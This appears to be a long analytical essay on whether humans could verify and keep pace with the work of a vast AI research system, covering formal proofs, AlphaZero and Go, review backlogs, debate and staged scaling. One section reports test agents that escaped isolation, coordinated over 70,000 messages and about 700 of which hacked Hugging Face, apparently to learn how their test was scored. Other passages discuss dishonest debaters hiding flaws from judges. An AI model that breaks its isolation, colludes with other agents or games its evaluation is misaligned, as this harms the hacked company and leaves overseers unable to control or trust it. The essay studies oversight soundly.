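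People can also believe they have followed an argument when they haven't. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that was short enough for any mathematician to read through. Others accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Kempe's attempt still contained key ideas of the eventual proof (Quanta Magazine, 2023).

Thomas Hales had the opposite difficulty with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. He and Samuel Ferguson completed the proof in 1998, with a long text and three major pieces of computer code. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees had such trouble verifying it that it was not published in full until 2006.

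In January 2003 Hales announced a project to write a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines this as a proof in which every inference has been checked back to the axioms of mathematics. In practice, a computer does the checking. The project took about 12 years. A computer can now verify the main statement in about five hours, apart from three large calculations that it handles separately. The four-colour theorem had a similar history. According to *four and more colors of mathematics* (2023), mathematicians fully accepted it after a simplified proof in 1994, which used computers for even more of the work, and Georges Gonthier formally verified the whole proof in 2004. In both cases, people became confident in the result because the checks improved, without surveying the proof themselves.

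If the example system wrote its proofs in this form, people could rely on theorems whose proofs none of them understood. They would still need to understand what each theorem states to know what they were relying on. Most work outside mathematics and software has no axioms to check it against, so people would need to understand the arguments for it too.

### The scholar and the air conditioner

People may struggle to understand a plan because they lack the idea or because they lack the facts behind it. Either can make an agent cognitively uncontainable, the earlier term for an agent whose possible strategies no human mind could fully conceive. We can call an agent weakly uncontainable if people would not have thought of its strategies but would see that they work once shown them.

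The Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool his house. He might not have thought of running river water over nearby surfaces, but he would understand the idea. He would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner. The companion article *strong uncontainability* adds that even if he imagined the exact blueprint, he would not expect it to work until somebody told him how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it has strategies that people would not expect to work until they learned more background facts like these.

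People might be unable to understand some ideas even after the best possible explanation, just as a chimpanzee presumably couldn't understand an air conditioner. Arbital leaves open whether a superintelligence would have abilities that people couldn't understand in this way. It sets aside as trivial the possibility that people could imitate a mind that does understand, by following rules and writing down every intermediate result. Someone who did this would be like a clerk who carries out a calculation correctly without knowing what it is for. Deutsch claims that people can do more than this, but his comparison with computers supports only the claim that people can carry out any procedure, not that they can understand it.

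At first, the example system would be only weakly uncontainable. It would start with facts that experts already know, so they could judge a plan from its first day once they saw it. Later plans would depend on its own discoveries. After a thousand subjective years of developing new concepts, it would be strongly uncontainable in many fields, even though its instances still thought at the human level. A single unpublished discovery could make it strongly uncontainable with respect to one plan.

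However, more thinking of the same kind should not produce ideas that people could never understand. An instance no more able than a human expert formed each new concept from earlier ones, so a teacher with good records could take students through the same steps. The eleventh-century householder could probably have learned thermodynamics himself, given a good teacher and enough years. The exceptions would be results that no instance had understood and subjects that nobody could learn in a lifetime.

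The air conditioner also depends on how pressure affects temperature, which people learned by experimenting with gases, not by thought alone. An AI without a laboratory would collect facts like this slowly, so its plans for physical machines might stay recognisable for much longer than its plans in mathematics or software.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tested whether people could learn them.

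AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and each position it considers produces a pattern of activity, *z*, inside its network. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that measures how strongly some feature is present in that activity. They compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with ones it had rejected, and looked for the simplest *v* that satisfied

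*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at every move. The feature thus had to be at least as strong throughout the line that AlphaZero preferred. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

They then kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required each concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than it fit games by human grandmasters, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

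Four grandmasters took part, all current or past holders of a world championship title. They first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
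|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study had no control group, so the gains may have come from an easier second set of puzzles, or from the grandmasters learning to look for odd moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept.

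In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking its opponent to drive it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero give up its queen a few moves later and come out better. Any strong player can follow these moves one at a time. The idea that connects them with the other puzzles for the same concept is much harder to state, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear.

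The grandmasters saw only a small, carefully selected part of what AlphaZero had learned. Many of the discarded ideas were probably familiar or applied to just one position, but others may have been too hard to teach. However, the grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and could not check how AlphaZero would respond to the moves they preferred. With unlimited time and the ability to test those moves, they might have learned considerably more.

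After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the weaker version of AlphaZero handled a concept as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This suggests that learning an idea from well-chosen examples can take far less work than discovering it.

### How human Go changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers evidence from many more people. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that in the second game, AlphaGo made a move that it had calculated a human would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing.

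*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used a Go program other than AlphaGo to grade 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. Each move was graded by how much it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. In the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when professionals could see its moves but not its reasoning, they hardly improved. They improved markedly after October 2017, when free programs began to show them how alternative moves compared and what would follow each one. Players on military service, who could not use these programs, did not improve.

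Access to the programs therefore seems to have caused the improvement. Seeing the reasoning was probably important, but players could now also practise against a superhuman opponent whenever they liked, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. The improvement was limited to the first 50 moves of a game. In the middle of the game, where positions are more complicated and vary more, professionals were about as far behind the program as before.

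Go players had done more than memorise the program's moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that their quality rose sharply after 66 years of little change. About 60% of the moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better.

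The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of professionals' moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release. The gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. Professionals may still have had more to learn at that point, because they have limited time to think during a game and their moves show only what they can use under pressure.

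It is less clear how much professionals' style changed permanently. They left familiar openings earlier for a while, but *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) calls the disruption modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded play. By contrast, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports that professionals, like the programs, now sustain positions in which different parts of the board depend more strongly on one another.

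Go is also unusually well suited to learning from a machine, because its rules never change and a program can grade any idea within seconds. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries shaping how people solve problems.

### Work that keeps growing

If the example system keeps running, it produces more work while people study what it has already done. Each instance completes 100 expert-years of work a year. A reader who learns ten times as fast as an expert discovers would need ten years to absorb one instance's first year of work, and by then the instance would have done another 900 expert-years.

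In Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, the narrator spends a year writing about one day of his life and realises that he will never catch up. Bertrand Russell pointed out that if Shandy lived for ever, he would eventually write about every day, while always falling further behind. The reader is in the same position. She will understand whatever the instance discovers in its tenth year by the end of her hundredth. If she lives for ever, she will eventually understand all of its work, but on any given date she will still have nine-tenths of the work done so far left to read.

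People could avoid this by stopping the system or by studying a fixed archive of its work. But in fields such as finance and computer security, other people respond to what a system does. By the time a reader understood how the system had broken into a network, the owners might have replaced that network.

### Understanding afterwards and anticipating beforehand

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that people could eventually understand the work. Whether a capability was expected depends on what forecasters believed before the system ran, regardless of what they learn later.

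Understanding the work afterwards is also much easier than predicting it. Anyone can confirm with a pencil that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but someone who has only the number 8,633 has to search for the factors. Similarly, in the earlier example of a 12-step search, a reader has to understand only the 12 choices the system made, while a forecaster has to consider a trillion possible routes.

If people had unlimited time before the system ran, they could do all the same thinking themselves, along with any experiments it required. Yampolskiy's proof would not rule this out, because it concerns minds smarter than ours. But people would then be making the discoveries, so they would have no need to predict them.

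Understanding past work can improve later forecasts. The grandmasters' final test in effect asked them to predict AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen, and they were right nearly twice as often after studying its earlier choices than before. They still missed more than half, even though the researchers had selected every puzzle to fit a concept they had just studied. Go professionals also found better moves in unfamiliar positions early in the game, but not in the middle. Someone who had mastered the example system's first year of work could probably predict its second year fairly well in fields where it kept using the same ideas, but much less well in fields where it adopted new ones.

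## Whether people could keep up in practice

People would have to check the example system's work while it kept producing more. How far behind they fell would depend on how much work it produced, how long that work took to check and how many people were available.

### How fast the backlog grows

The checking cost is the human time needed to verify a piece of work, as a fraction of the expert time needed to produce it. If a system does *W* expert-years of work a year, the checking cost is *c* and *R* people review full time, the backlog grows each year by

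*c* × *W* − *R*

reviewer-years. If this is zero or less, the reviewers keep up. The example system does 10 million expert-years of work a year, so 1,000 reviewers would fare as follows.

| Checking cost | Time to check one expert-year of work | Reviewer-years needed for one year's output | Time 1,000 reviewers would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 hours | 1 million | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 20 hours | 100,000 | 100 years |
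| 0.1% | 2 hours | 10,000 | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 12 minutes | 1,000 | 1 year |

A thousand reviewers could keep up with the AI only if each could check a year of expert work in 12 minutes. In that time, a reviewer could read a summary of it but not find out whether the work is correct.

More reviewers would help. If checking takes 1% as much effort as doing the work, the system needs 100,000 reviewers, one for each instance, or about 1% of the world's ten million researchers. A determined government or a group of large companies could conceivably arrange that. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows only about 4% a year, while the AI population grows 25-fold a year. At those rates, the system would need about a quarter of all researchers after one year and about six times as many as exist after two.

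Reviewers could also leave most of the work unchecked. Nobody needs to verify a failed attempt, or a report that no one will use. If people acted on only one result in a hundred and checked only those, 1,000 reviewers would be enough, assuming that checking a result takes 1% of the effort of producing it. But instances use one another's results, so a result that no person sees may support one that people act on.

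### When later work rests on unchecked work

Suppose an instance does 25 doctorate-sized projects in a row, as it could in a year, and each relies on the one before. If each project has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all 25 are sound is about 78%. At 5%, it falls to 28%. A reviewer who reads only the last project may find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in an earlier project it relies on.

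This calculation is somewhat pessimistic. Later work often exposes earlier mistakes, as when a program crashes because of a fault in a library it uses, and many mistakes can be fixed without changing the conclusion. Reviewers can also start with the results that most others depend on. Still, although the instances could redo a year of work fairly quickly, people may have built a factory or treated patients based on the faulty results before anyone finds the mistake.

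### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

A small backlog of this kind already exists in mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026. An unreleased AI model had produced the results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

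If every manuscript counts as a separate result, the total is about 2,200 hours of thinking, excluding failures. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of one person's work. Two weeks is only a guess, and some proofs would need far longer. Checking could still count as easy under the definition used here, since two weeks is only 4% of a year and an expert might have needed years to find one of these proofs. A backlog can build up even when checking a proof is much easier for an expert than finding it, because the AI finds proofs so quickly.

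The first corrections came within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

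By late November, about 42% of the main results had computer-checked proofs in Lean. Nobody appears to have published a count of the results that independent mathematicians have confirmed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified at that point.

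Poorly written manuscripts take more work to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Quality varies, though, and another mathematician told reporters that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones did.

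Some manuscripts also rest on others that nobody has checked. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which looks for new mathematical methods in 38 groups of results from the release, identifies one group that depends on an unverified manuscript from another. It also lists several famous claims whose proofs it did not check independently. People have thus begun to build on the release before verifying it, although this study does flag the unverified work.

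Published research has already been growing faster than the number of scientists who could review it. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the preprint server arXiv received 284,486 papers in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were up another 30%.

### A software company that doubled its output

Unread work in mathematics can sit in a queue, but a company that needs to ship software may use unread code anyway. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging.

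The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers each wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold. Some of this increase would have happened anyway. He and colleagues' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, is that AI use raised a developer's output 1.46-fold.

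| Measure | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first three rows are relative to early 2025. People wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, because the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the share that got a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment.

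This caused no obvious harm. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so the results may not be typical.

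A count of work awaiting review would have missed most of this backlog, because the company merged the code and nobody reviewed it afterward. The example system's users would also be tempted to accept work without reading it, on a much larger scale, especially if the first few thousand unread results turned out well.

### An incident investigators pieced together afterwards

After something goes wrong, people sometimes have to work out what AI agents did. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

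The main reports appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

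Because records survived, the investigators could establish roughly how many agents took part, how much they communicated and what they were probably trying to do. The investigators had good reason to write "seemed" in a finding about motives, however, and reading 70,000 items at one a minute would take a person about seven months of full-time work. In 44 days, a single instance of the example system would do at least 12 years of expert work. An investigation at this pace could explain an incident and help prevent similar ones, but people could not use it to follow what the system was doing at the time.

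### Machine-checked proofs

If people can't hire enough reviewers, they need to make each result less work to check. Formal proof reduces that work the most, because reviewers then need to read only the theorem's statement and definitions. Formalising and verifying a proof by machine can also be quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the proof in OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify.

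The remaining human task is to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, and this is error-prone. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how mathematicians translated 50 published theorems into formal language and reviewed the translations by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, and found that seven of the other published theorems lacked a necessary assumption. A larger collection of 3,604 statements has needed 511 corrections of this kind.

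The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked for a Lean version of the argument, ChatGPT produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The computer accepted the Lean proof even though the written proof was wrong.

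Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean version needs five, because the two use different arguments. They argue that the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is correct, though they don't claim the proof is wrong, so anyone who wants to learn from the paper still has to check it in the ordinary way. They also prove that no general method can always resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose, but that result concerns every possible text and doesn't settle how well AI can translate typical ones.

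A computer can also verify a theorem that is weaker than the one announced. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, it gave the 1,147-page text to five physicists, who kept it private while they checked it. After the Lean code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post openly hostile to OpenAI, argued that the code establishes only a weak form of existence. The passage it quotes from the official statement of the prize problem does specifically exclude such results. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the physicists' assessment mainly confirms that the formal proof matches the claims made for it.

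Formal proof is therefore a very good way to check whether a precise statement is true, but it is much less useful for learning what somebody has discovered. It is seldom available outside mathematics and software.

### Sampling

Reviewers can check a random sample of any kind of work. If they check 300 reports and find no serious mistakes, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1% of all the reports contain one, because a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number checked. The sample doesn't need to grow with the output, so 300 checks would do for 100,000 reports or 100 million.

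Sampling measures the usual quality of work but is poor at finding rare catastrophic mistakes. If ten reports in 100,000 contain one, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including any of those ten. The sample also has to be random. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts were all from one field, and he looked at them soon after the release, so the single formal proof he found can't be used to estimate how many there are among the other 692. Above all, reviewers have to be able to recognise a mistake. Reviewers can instead concentrate on the work that could do the most harm, but only if they can tell in advance which work that is.

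### Splitting work into parts

A large task may be easier to check in parts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method called amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train the assistant to produce the combined answers directly. The person uses the improved assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In each round, the person only has to divide a question sensibly and combine the answers.

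Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, tested this on five simple computing tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The AI learned to solve them without seeing correct answers to the full problems. This showed that the method can work on tasks that programmers already knew how to divide into smaller ones.

Ought, a non-profit research group, studied whether ordinary reasoning can be divided into small steps, an idea it called factored cognition. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues had a language model answer questions about scientific papers this way. When an answer was wrong, a person found the step that had failed and split it further. The share of clinical trials for which the model correctly described the placebo rose from 25% to 65%. People could see where the reasoning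 went wrong, which is hard with a single long answer, but about a third of the placebo descriptions were still wrong.

The main doubt about splitting up the checking is that a whole may be wrong even when each part looks right. A contract with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs, and a loophole may depend on just one of them. Reviewers who each see a single clause will miss it unless somebody thought to ask about that pair. Similarly, a reviewer might see nothing alarming in any one of 70,000 messages between agents. Splitting the work also does little to reduce the total amount of checking, so AI reviewers still have to check most of the parts.

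### Debate

Debate is a way of choosing which parts of an argument a person should look at. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, too many to read. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One defends the conclusion, and the other picks the claim it considers false, then a claim beneath that one, and so on to the bottom. The judge sees ten claims at each level, 60 in all, and has to settle only the last dispute.

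In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs debate before a judge. They showed that, if both sides debate perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle a far larger class of questions than by reading a single argument. In their experiment, a program acting as judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two opposing AI debaters chose them. Debate also helped human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where they answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after hearing a debate and 60% of the time without one.

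A dishonest debater can counter by making the argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and that one of the million claims must therefore be wrong, but not know which one. Barnes and Christiano called this problem "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI breaks the argument into claims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win without needing vastly more computation than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that very small errors in those estimates do not change the conclusion, and many long arguments may not meet that condition.

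Experiments suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI. When the gap was large enough that the stronger side would be expected to win about ten games for each one it lost, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% of the time in three other games. Instances of the example system are no cleverer than an expert judge, which should make debate work better. But they would have a hundred times as long to prepare, and a judge with an hour to hear a case that took years to build is at a serious disadvantage.

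### When AI does the analysis

Most of these methods hand some of the checking to AI. When OpenAI published an earlier set of proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, but stated that the AI had generated the arguments and that it would be wrong to claim human authorship. The head of an accounting firm can likewise be responsible for work that others did, but being responsible for work doesn't guarantee understanding it.

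Analysis done mostly by AI could reasonably count as human if people would probably notice when it was wrong, which depends a great deal on what the AI reports. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checker called OSVerify that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes, but experts confirmed them, and the main conclusions survived once the proofs had been revised. This was human analysis with a very good assistant, because a person can confirm a mistake fairly easily once it has been pointed out.

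A report that there are no mistakes is much harder to confirm. The same paper describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by three advanced AI models found nothing wrong. OSVerify, running on an older model, then found an error that affected three places in the proof. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 4,000 cases. Either this error was very hard for those models to see or they shared a blind spot, and people who relied on the twelve clean reports could not have known this. The cases in the paper may have been chosen because they favor OSVerify, but even one such case is a reason not to count AI reviews as independent checks.

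The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If informed forecasters use AI to predict what the example system will do and come to believe the prediction, the capability still counts as expected. But if they can only get the prediction by having a similar system do the same work first, they have the same problem with that system and still have to decide whether to believe it.

### Growing the system in stages

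People could also do more of the analysis before the full system runs. They could increase its speed, budget and number of instances step by step, and study each stage before starting the next. If there were 1,000 reviewers and checking work took 1% of the effort of doing it, people could fully check the work of at most 1,000 instances, or 1% of the final number. Seven doublings from there would bring the number of instances past 100,000. With three months of study per stage, this would take 21 months.

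It would help to increase speed and the number of instances separately. Ten instances running at full speed for a year would do 1,000 expert-years of work, which ten reviewers could check in a year if checking took 1% as much time as the work itself. Each instance would still build a chain of reasoning 100 expert-years long, so this small experiment could show, with fairly few resources, what such long chains make possible before anyone added more instances. Other runs could test the effects of numbers by using many instances for a short time.

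Extrapolating from small runs has worked fairly well in some respects. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws, the formulas that relate computing power to performance, have been highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. They would be most useful for predicting average performance on familiar tasks at the next doubling of computing power.

Staging would be least useful for abilities that appear only above a certain scale. A thousand instances running for a month do about 8,000 expert-years of work. If a discovery needs 100,000, a trial of that size will show no sign of it. Small trials also can't show everything that large groups do. A test with ten agents would have revealed little about how 700 might coordinate an attack. Staging would still limit the size of each surprise, since people would meet new abilities in a system at most twice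 as large as one they had already studied.

Another objection is that nobody would wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 25-fold yearly growth, and at that rate a rival's AI population could grow about 280-fold during those 21 months. A company that expected this would be under great pressure to shorten the stages or treat them as a formality.

### Slowing down

The case for slowing development is that human judgement takes time, and nobody can speed it up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical past century in which technology changed at its actual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have had to make the same decisions with far less time to understand them. The paper quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He believed the Americans would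 have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

Critics doubt that a slowdown would be long enough to matter. In a six-month pause, 1,000 reviewers could do 500 reviewer-years of checking. That is 0.5% of what one year of the example system's output would require, if checking takes 1% of the effort of doing the work. For the reviewers to keep up permanently, the system's operators would have to run it at a hundredth of its capacity and give up most of what they built it for. If the pause came before the system existed, people would have only smaller systems to study. And if companies kept buying chips during the pause, the next system could be a bigger jump than it would have been without one.

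They also doubt that companies would keep to it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so a company can stop when it has a concrete reason. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An agreement that bound all the leading companies would remove this competitive reason to continue, but someone would have to verify compliance.

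The figures for the pause are based on people spending it reading, but they could instead look for faster ways to check the output. If six months of research cut the checking time from 1% to 0.1%, it would save 90,000 reviewer-years on every later year of output, compared with the 500 gained by reading. Nobody knows whether this is possible outside fields like mathematics and software, where a computer can already do much of the checking.
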